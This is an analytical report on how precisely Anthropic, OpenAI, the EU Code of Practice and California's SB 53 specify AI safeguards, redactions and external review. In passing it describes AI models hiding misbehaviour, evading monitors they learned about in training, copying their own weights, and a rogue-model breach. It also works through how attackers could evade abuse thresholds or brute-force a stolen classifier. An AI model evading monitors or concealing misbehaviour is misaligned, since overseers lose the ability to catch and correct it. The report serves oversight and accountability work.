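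Exact wording had already exposed smaller lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, a lapse nobody could have identified if the policy had promised only "regular" testing. Anthropic judged that the delay posed minimal risk and extended the interval to six months.

### One set of biology safeguards for many OpenAI models

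OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. This classification was also a precaution. The main new safeguard was a two-stage monitor, in which a fast classifier flagged conversations about biology and a slower reasoning model then checked whether their content was dangerous. The Preparedness Framework gave automated monitoring as an example of a safeguard, but it required only that OpenAI decide, through its own procedure, that the safeguards were sufficient.

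OpenAI then applied a common set of safeguards to successive models. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was deploying the model with "the corresponding suite of safeguards we use for GPT-5". In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, OpenAI referred to the safeguards for "other models in the GPT-5 family".

Reusing safeguards makes sense, since OpenAI has had time to find and repair their weaknesses. But readers of the later cards have to look elsewhere to find out what the safeguards are. If OpenAI updated its classifiers between releases, the phrase "GPT-5 family" wouldn't identify which version protected a particular model. A coding model that works through long tasks with software tools can also be misused in different ways from a chatbot, so evidence that the safeguards worked for one is only partial evidence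 that they will work for the other.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of its High threshold for cybersecurity but expected its models to cross it "in the near future". About eleven weeks later, it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that this model had reached the threshold but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less cautious and called it the company's first model to reach High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026).

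OpenAI listed four safeguards: safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access for users who need the most advanced capabilities, and enforcement informed by threat intelligence. The framework mentions trusted access as one potential safeguard. All four safeguards mainly protect against people who misuse the model.

The framework also requires safeguards against misalignment for a model that is High in cybersecurity. These are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do, and they must be in place before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning widespread use by OpenAI's own staff and systems. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before deploying GPT-5.3-Codex. It claimed that OpenAI had therefore violated California's AI safety law, which carries civil penalties and, as Fortune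 (2026) reported, prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. According to that report, the extra safeguards are needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

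| | When are safeguards against misalignment due? | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's reading | When a model is High in cybersecurity | Yes |
| OpenAI's reading | When a model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy | No |

The two readings give different answers only for a model that is very good at hacking but can't act independently for long. There is a reasonable case for treating such a model differently, because a model that needs frequent human direction has fewer chances to carry out a harmful plan of its own. But OpenAI introduced the second condition in a document about one model, released with that model. Someone who had read only the framework would have had little reason to expect it. OpenAI had known for months that a model would probably cross the threshold soon, so it had time to amend the clause first.

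OpenAI's reading also makes the requirement depend on whether the model has long-range autonomy, which outsiders would struggle to check. In its system card, OpenAI says the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". A critic could cite this as evidence of such autonomy. OpenAI could answer that users can steer the model while it works, and that finishing a long coding job isn't the same as pursuing a plan unsupervised. Without a stated test, such as the length of task a model can complete with no human help, both descriptions could be accurate.

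OpenAI would have done better to accept that the requirement applied and argue that the model's limited autonomy satisfied it. The framework lists a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously as one example of what safeguards against misalignment should establish. By arguing that the requirement didn't apply, OpenAI avoided having to present its evidence under the clause and have the Safety Advisory Group assess it.

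The allegation also has a weakness, because the Midas Project relied on what OpenAI had published, and a company can have internal safeguards that it doesn't describe. Outsiders can test a public model, but they can't observe how OpenAI's staff use it or how the company monitors that use. The missing description is a good reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it doesn't by itself prove that the safeguards were missing.

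In July 2026, after reports of rogue models, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards. Fortune (2026) described the February episode as a claim by safety experts that OpenAI had disputed, not as a regulator's finding. OpenAI had underestimated the model responsible for the Hugging Face breach, which shows the risk of making protection depend on a judgement about what a model can do. A clause that applied to every High model would still depend on OpenAI's assessment of each model's hacking ability, but a mistake about a model's autonomy wouldn't remove the protection.

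### Anthropic meets its research threshold

The public had very little warning before Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner compared three versions of the same passage in Anthropic's securities filings. On 26 October the company said it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, eight days before the disclosure, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.

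The policy's "observe or expect" wording allowed Anthropic to decide this early. The threshold can be met if the company expects AI capabilities to improve at twice their earlier rate, even if it has not yet observed this, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the policy's example, models would normally improve ninefold in a year by a measure that combines computing power and more efficient algorithms. At twice that rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

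The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, so readers could not tell how close the company was to the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

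For this threshold, Anthropic's policy contains five promises that begin with "We will". An outsider can check some of them much more easily than others.

| What Anthropic promises | Can an outsider check it? | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Complete significant "moonshot" research projects in security | Partly | Anthropic's own progress updates; the policy doesn't say how many projects or what counts as "significant" |
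| Keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems | No | Access to Anthropic's internal systems |
| Carry out systematic assessments of its models' alignment | Partly | The results and methods that Anthropic chooses to publish |
| Make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than its bug bounty participants | Partly | Published counts for biological weapons classifiers; outsiders can't rerun the comparison |
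| Publish Risk Reports on all of this, with external review | Mostly | The public report, the reviewer's identity and the published review |

The logging promise is one of the most important because it addresses a danger that grows as AI does more of the research. Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", which would make them hard for people to understand or control. Under the policy, it will search its logs for security threats, training that departs from the published principles for its models, and worrying behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". Outsiders could read about the logging in a Risk Report but would need inside access to learn whether the logs were complete.

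The promise to assess alignment is more specific about method. The assessments must "meaningfully" incorporate mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and red-teaming that tests whether Anthropic's own auditing methods can find problems. Anyone could see that a published assessment using neither had fallen short, but if it used a little of each, readers would have to decide what "meaningfully" requires.

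Anthropic had at least begun the security research before the threshold was crossed. It reported in April 2026 that it had launched its planned moonshot projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. But the policy describes the projects as exploring ways to reach "unprecedented levels of security", so Anthropic could finish every project, conclude that none of the methods was practical, and keep its promise without making the weights any harder to steal.

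Risk Reports give outsiders the most material to examine, partly because the policy requires one every three to six months. The next after August 2026 is due by the end of February 2027. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, which critics can dispute separately. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that known misalignment would cause little expected harm. An appendix on internal monitoring has several pages on automated monitoring and how well it performs, but less than a page on the security of the weights.

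External review of these reports also has terms that outsiders can check. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic and must state any disagreement with the report's main claims. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. But the November announcement may not have made a review compulsory, because the policy's detailed rules automatically require one only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a particular model that Anthropic has judged to cross the threshold. Anthropic must also arrange a review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which approves the reviewers, requests one, but that review can be private.

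Another clause requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose much greater research or misalignment risks than any model it has publicly analysed. This could force an earlier disclosure, but outsiders won't know when the 30 days begin unless Anthropic announces the determination.

### Steps that weren't in the policy

Some of the most concrete measures Anthropic announced that month are not among the five promises. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described them on 30 November in an essay on slowing the development of frontier AI. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve the quality of the model's alignment.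 The company would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to improve its successors. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents these measures as voluntary first steps towards principles that Amodei wants legislators to adopt, so they were not simply consequences of crossing the threshold. The policy allows Anthropic to pause development whenever the company considers this appropriate, but it requires a delay at this threshold only in certain situations that depend on Anthropic's competitors. Someone who had studied the policy on 9 November could have predicted more logging and more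 Risk Reports, but not a six-week delay.

The new measures also differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The waiting period has an exact length, but only people inside Anthropic can see when the company starts using a model for research, and the company decides which models "advance the frontier". To confirm the six-week delay, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic had planned to begin. The outside evaluators who now work inside the company might be able to check both.

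Anyone can check the pause in releases, because a new model on general sale would end it. But the reported aim is only that safety and security should keep up with development, which leaves open which safeguards have to be ready first. When Anthropic releases its next advanced model, outsiders won't know what changed to justify ending the pause.

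## How much must stay secret, and can outsiders check what is hidden?

Developers withhold much of the information that outsiders would need to check their safeguards, and some of their reasons are good. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that malicious actors could use some of this information, and that some of it, such as details about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. In its policy, Anthropic also cites the privacy of individuals and legal duties, including export controls and contracts with other companies.

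Attackers can use published details of a safeguard to evade it. Suppose a company reviews any account that asks 20 blocked questions about pathogens in a week. An attacker who knows the threshold can stop at 19 and wait, but without that knowledge they would have to guess and might lose the account. The attacker could also be an AI model. METR's *Updates* warned in October 2026 that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and advised treating the tools that monitor them as security-critical. If a company published a detailed description of its monitor, later models might learn from their training data how to avoid it.

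Commercial secrecy usually protects the company more than the public, although a leaked training method could help a less careful developer catch up. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weaker reason to hide a passage that readers need in order to judge a catastrophic risk.

### Does security depend on secrecy?

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Modern encryption follows this principle. Amazon encrypts its model data with AES-256, a public method that researchers have spent decades checking for flaws. A thief who knows the method still has to find one key among 2²⁵⁶. A company can also replace a leaked key quickly, which it can't do with a secret design that former employees remember.

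Much of weight security fits the principle. A thief who reads that two people must approve each copy of the weights still needs a second person's approval. A hard limit on outgoing data still slows down a thief who knows what the limit is.

Classifiers fit it less well because they have no key. The nearest equivalent is the classifier's learned numbers, which the company can change only by retraining it. Every blocked or answered request also reveals a little about those numbers. Suppose one in 10,000 rewordings of a dangerous question gets past a classifier, and the company bans an account after 20 blocked attempts. An attacker using the public product would need about 500 accounts to find a rewording that works. With a stolen copy of the classifier, the attacker could try 100 rewordings a second and expect to find one in under two minutes, without the company noticing.

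A developer can reasonably keep its classifiers' weights and alert settings private. But Kerckhoffs's principle is still a useful warning, since attackers can probe a public product for as long as they like. A safeguard is probably too weak if it would fail as soon as people knew what kind it was.

### What an attacker would learn

"Details about safeguards" covers several kinds of information, and they differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

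| Information | Example | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Under 1% of novices' attempts succeed | Almost nothing |
| Attacker class | Security should stop criminal groups, but not states | A state learns that it has a better chance |
| Kind of control | Two people approve each access to the weights | Some help with planning |
| Test results | Experts needed 60 hours to get past the classifier | Little from a total, a great deal from a transcript of a working attack |
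| Configuration | Alert settings, locations of decoy files, classifier weights | A great deal |

The first three rows contain most of what makes a clause exact, and developers already publish some of it without obvious harm. For example, Google DeepMind's framework names the attackers its security levels should stop, and Amazon's describes its encryption.

Whether test results should stay secret depends partly on timing. Announcing a serious weakness before fixing it invites attacks, so it makes sense for a company to wait. Software companies often agree on a fixed period, such as 90 days, after which the person who found a flaw may publish it. Without such a deadline, a company that promises to publish once it has fixed the weakness might never publish.

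A developer can therefore accept an exact duty and keep the implementation private. It could promise, for instance:

"Before our staff use a High model as an agent, we will monitor all its actions. Every six months, an outside team will plant 100 harmful actions of its own choosing, and the monitor must alert staff to at least 90 of them within 30 minutes. We will publish the count within 90 days."

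If the monitor caught 93, readers would know that the company had kept its promise, and critics could still argue that 90 was too low. An attacker would learn that some harmful actions get through, but not which ones or why.

The outside team would have to keep its planted actions secret, as with any set of test jailbreaks. Technical methods can hide a test from the company taking it. In MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), three Google DeepMind researchers describe an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect such arrangements to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

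### Anthropic's redaction rules

Anthropic has some of the most detailed published rules on what it may withhold. It aims to minimise redactions in its Risk Reports and promises to disclose that each one exists, usually with a brief reason. It lists legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, but the list is open-ended. The intellectual property ground includes "confidential business information", which could describe nearly anything a company doesn't want to publish.

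Under Anthropic's definition, a report is "significantly redacted" if it omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, so that someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. This test is sensible, and it helps determine when external review becomes compulsory. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust apply it, and an outside researcher can't do so without seeing what was omitted.

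Anthropic's main check on what it withholds is to give the full report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. A group that large makes a serious omission risky, though its members would be criticising their own employer's report.

The August 2026 Risk Report shows how much an omission can change a reader's impression. The public version placed the acceleration of Anthropic's research below the threshold's factor of two without showing how close it was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible.

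The missing sentence seems unlikely to have helped an attacker. Anthropic could have withheld the figures and still published the conclusion that it might already have passed a factor of two.

The public report did include unflattering disclosures, however. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary aimed at security professionals, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another disclosure, about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

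### What reviewers found behind the redactions

METR read the unredacted August report and, in October, published a review of its section on misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. This was their best guess, and they based it mainly on the models not yet being capable enough, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also reported that examples withheld from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

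Anthropic's plan for models capable of dangerous sabotage consists mainly of describing its monitoring and the risk, so leaving out the less favourable examples weakens the safeguard clause. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of a monitor failing would be useful to an attacker. But it could have told readers that the withheld examples were less favourable than the published ones, as METR later did.

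METR's review showed outsiders the direction of the correction but not its size. The review was also "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report, so METR could assess the examples Anthropic had written down but couldn't look for others. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

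For its November review of the section on automated research, METR had much more non-public data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. That right is valuable because redactions don't always matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions except where noted, so readers could concentrate on the exceptions.

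Some requests for secrecy have little to do with attackers. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model with published weights. METR had recommended clearer criteria for OpenAI's capability thresholds, and it compared a draft paper with the final version to show how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR disclosed the removal, and its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some evidence about whether the criteria had become clearer.

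Reviewers can learn more by attacking a safeguard than by reading about it. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, METR announced a similar exercise at OpenAI, with one tester from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, and METR could announce this without giving attackers instructions. But readers can't tell from these results whether the monitoring was adequate, because neither company had said in advance how many vulnerabilities would be too many.

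### Who may look, and who may redact

Since October, evaluators have begun working inside both companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has six people at Anthropic and that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI's terms vary by assessor, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two sets of these terms.

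| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like", with company equipment and internal tools | Limited to agreed questions about whether models subvert oversight | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and records of past runs |
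| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, or Apollo must establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

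Apollo's rule about employees could keep the public from learning about specific gaps in safeguards. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds other evidence. If OpenAI declines, the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let Apollo say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The public would then know that information was missing, but might not know that it concerned a gap in monitoring.

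Under its terms, Transluce cannot publish results about internal models before their release, when some required safeguards must already be in place. It therefore could not have published results about the model behind the Hugging Face breach, which was unreleased. OpenAI's board would still have seen the results, because its Safety and Security Committee receives the complete findings. Transluce will report which requests for more access OpenAI declined.

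Critics think OpenAI's programme is too narrow. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

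In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) makes the more basic objection that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR's social ties to AI company staff, which METR discloses, would disqualify many of its employees under the rules for financial auditors. The first objection applies to every voluntary arrangement, however good its terms. The second problem arises partly because few people have the necessary expertise, so it should become less serious as the field grows.

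Giving outsiders access also gives attackers more places to steal secrets from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own this year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. The risk is smaller if evaluators work on the company's premises and equipment, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI, and take away only their conclusions.

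### An auditor needs a criterion

An auditor with unlimited access still couldn't determine whether a developer had kept a promise to use "appropriate" safeguards. The auditor could describe the safeguards and give an opinion, but another auditor with the same access could reach the opposite conclusion without either making a mistake.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. The questions below show how much precision matters.

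| Question for the auditor | What a "yes" establishes |
|---|---|
| Did the company publish its risk reports on time, with the chief executive's approval? | It followed its procedure |
| Is the company's monitoring adequate? | This auditor thinks so |
| Did the monitor catch at least 90 of 100 planted actions within 30 minutes? | The monitor met a stated test on that occasion |

The annual third-party review of Anthropic's compliance addresses only the first kind of question. It has some value, since a company that misses its own deadlines may be careless elsewhere too. But Anthropic could have passed such a review during the eleven months when it didn't notice the gap in its classifiers. An auditor who had to test the classifiers against a stated standard would have had a much better chance of finding the gap.

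Even a thorough audit needs a standard that defines what result would count as a failure. MINT Research describes four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits proposed by AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. These levels can help readers decide how much confidence to place in an audit, but the auditor still needs a standard to audit against.

Cotra instead thinks outsiders should mainly investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Other scientists could then judge both the evidence and the evaluators' competence. A fixed test might miss the most important problem, or encourage a company to prepare for that test and little else.

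That argument is strong for open-ended investigation of misaligned models, but weaker for safeguards such as two-person approval, where a clear test is already possible. Redactions also prevent the evidence from being published, and Cotra acknowledges that perfect transparency won't be achievable.

Secrecy does less harm when a developer has published the test its safeguards must meet and the pass mark. An auditor can then report the result in one sentence and keep almost everything else confidential, whether the full report goes to the board or, where the law requires it, to a regulator. If the developer has promised only "adequate" monitoring, readers have to judge the evidence themselves, and developers often have the best reason to withhold the evidence that would help most.

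## What do laws require a framework to say about safeguards?

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now attach legal duties to frontier AI safety frameworks. A law could require developers to name their safeguards or set a target for them, or only to describe their approach. The EU comes closest to naming measures, though mainly for the security of model weights, and developers report most of the detail to a regulator rather than publish it. California requires developers to publish a description of their approach and can fine those that don't follow it.

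### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. Providers must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

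Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). When the Code came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

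A signatory must write a framework with measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. For each tier, the framework needs only "a high-level description" of the safeguards the signatory would have to put in place. A signatory could probably comply by writing, "At this tier, we will filter requests and answers and check the identity of users who need advanced biology help." This names two measures but doesn't specify how well either must work. The Seoul commitments were likewise stricter about thresholds than about safeguards.

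The Code limits how long a developer can put off specifying safeguards. At least one tier must lie beyond the developer's current models, so the developer has to describe, however briefly, the safeguards for a model it hasn't built. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have left its ASL-4 deployment safeguards entirely to "a future update".

A developer can also specify safeguards much more exactly. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template based mainly on the Code. It requires a hypothetical company to meet RAND's SL3 security goal before developing a model that could guide non-experts through making chemical or biological weapons. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of users who want advanced help in these fields and verify that "thousands of hours of red-teaming" turn up no universal jailbreak. METR notes that the Code doesn't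 prescribe any of these measures and that they may not be sufficient.

### Deployment safeguards under the Code

The Code requires deployment safeguards that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". It gives eight examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring answers and limiting early access to vetted users, but none is compulsory.

The Code's glossary makes this wording stricter than it looks. It defines "including" as introducing the minimum required, so every signatory's safeguards must withstand attack to some degree. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for reducing systemic risk. The Code's preamble adds that signatories will often have to adopt at least the "state of the art", which the glossary says goes beyond best practice. So if one company published a much better classifier, a competitor still using an older one might have to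 justify its choice to the regulator.

Whether safeguards are "sufficiently" robust depends on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The company must justify those criteria and include a safety margin that allows for people getting around its safeguards, and it may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. The Code sets no maximum risk, so one company could accept one expected catastrophe per 100 years while another accepts only one per 10,000 years, and both could comply if the regulator found their reasoning adequate.

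Signatories also have to test whether their safeguards work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. They must use state-of-the-art methods, but the Code doesn't set a pass mark.

### Security safeguards under the Code

The Code is much more specific about security. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its security should stop, which must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The copy of the Code published by the Future of Life Institute defines these outside groups as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They resemble the criminal groups that RAND's SL3 should stop. Protection against states depends on whether the company expects them to attack.

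The Code defines insider threats broadly enough to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrators and AI models that copy their own weights. A signatory couldn't leave insiders out of its security goal altogether, but the definition doesn't specify how skilled an insider the security must stop. A company might still try to exclude the most sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic did for ASL-3 shortly before the Code appeared.

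An appendix lists 25 security objectives, each paired with one or more default measures. The table shows five of them.

| Objective | Default measure | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy of the weights | A secure internal registry of all devices and locations that store them | Very little |
| Prevent unauthorised access to stored or moving weights | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with keys on a dedicated security chip | When encryption is "appropriate" |
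| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Explicit authorisation for each person and program, with checks at least every six months | Who needs access |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and compromised accounts | A limit on how many people have less restricted access to the weights | The number of people |
| Find gaps in network and physical security | "Frequent" red-teaming, as appropriate | How often, and how strong the red team must be |

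A company that departs from a default must use another measure that achieves the same objective, and explain the substitution to the regulator. For example, a company that keeps its encryption keys in a separate hardware device, instead of on the chip that the Code specifies, would have to show that the device protects the keys well enough. This gives engineers some freedom but still gives auditors something definite to check.

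The list still has gaps. It doesn't require a second person to approve access to the weights. It calls for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and the company will usually be the first to judge that. The security duties also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead.

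### What the regulator sees and what the public sees

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, receives each signatory's unredacted framework within five business days of its approval. It also receives a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version.

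The Model Report must describe every safeguard on the model it covers. The company must explain how its deployment safeguards meet the Code's standard and what their limitations are. For security, the report must include the Security Goal, the measures that meet it and how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report. Only national security laws can justify redactions. A regulator with the Model Report could tell which safeguards a company had built for a particular model, even if the company's framework described them only in general terms.

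The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information and details whose disclosure would weaken a safeguard. An outsider might therefore never learn that a company had replaced one of the default security measures.

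xAI's framework shows how this works. The separate "Security Goal" document that it promises to maintain has the same name as the goal in the Code. The AI Office must receive the goal in the Model Report, but the Code doesn't require xAI to publish it in full. Readers of the public framework can therefore be left unsure which state-sponsored attackers xAI has promised to stop, even if the regulator knows.

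### Enforcement in late 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

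Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the Commission was asking how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how they monitor models after release, and how much access they give to outside evaluators (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it.

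In September, a Commission spokesperson said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security and safety practices in response.

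These questions could produce more detail than the framework requirement does, but the Commission still has to check whether the answers are true. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

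### What California's SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its framework requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that "describes how" they approach a list of subjects. The subjects most relevant to safeguards are listed below, based on the statute and a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

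| Subject | What the developer must describe | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigations | How it applies them, based on its assessments of dangerous capabilities | Which safeguards it will use and how well they must work |
| Adequacy | How it reviews them when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company | What counts as adequate |
| Standards | How it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" | Which standards it uses, and how much of each |
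| Weight security | How it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders | Which controls it uses and how capable an attacker they must stop |
| Outside assessment | How it uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations work | What access they get and what result they must find |

None of these clauses names a safeguard or sets a target. The weight security clause is the most specific because it covers insiders as well as outsiders, so a framework that discussed only outsiders would be incomplete. The adequacy clause requires a description of a process, so a company could comply by explaining that a committee reviews the safeguards before each release, without saying what would lead the committee to reject them.

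California makes more of the framework public than the EU does, because developers must publish the document itself instead of a summary. The law firm ZwillGen explains that they may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But these rules apply only to what a company has written down, so a company that has never set a pass mark has none to publish or redact.

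The state receives some information that the public doesn't. Developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an amendment made these summaries confidential and removed the assessments from the public disclosure requirements. The same set of amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

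### Why a vaguer framework is harder to breach

A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so what it writes in the framework determines much of what it can be fined for. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

Suppose one developer promises that its biology classifier will let through fewer than 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and a test finds that it lets through 1.4%. The developer has broken its framework. A competitor promises only "appropriate protections", and its classifier lets through 10% of the same attacks, about seven times as many. The attorney general would have a much harder case against the competitor, because someone would first have to establish what was appropriate. The first developer can avoid another breach next year by deleting the number from its framework.

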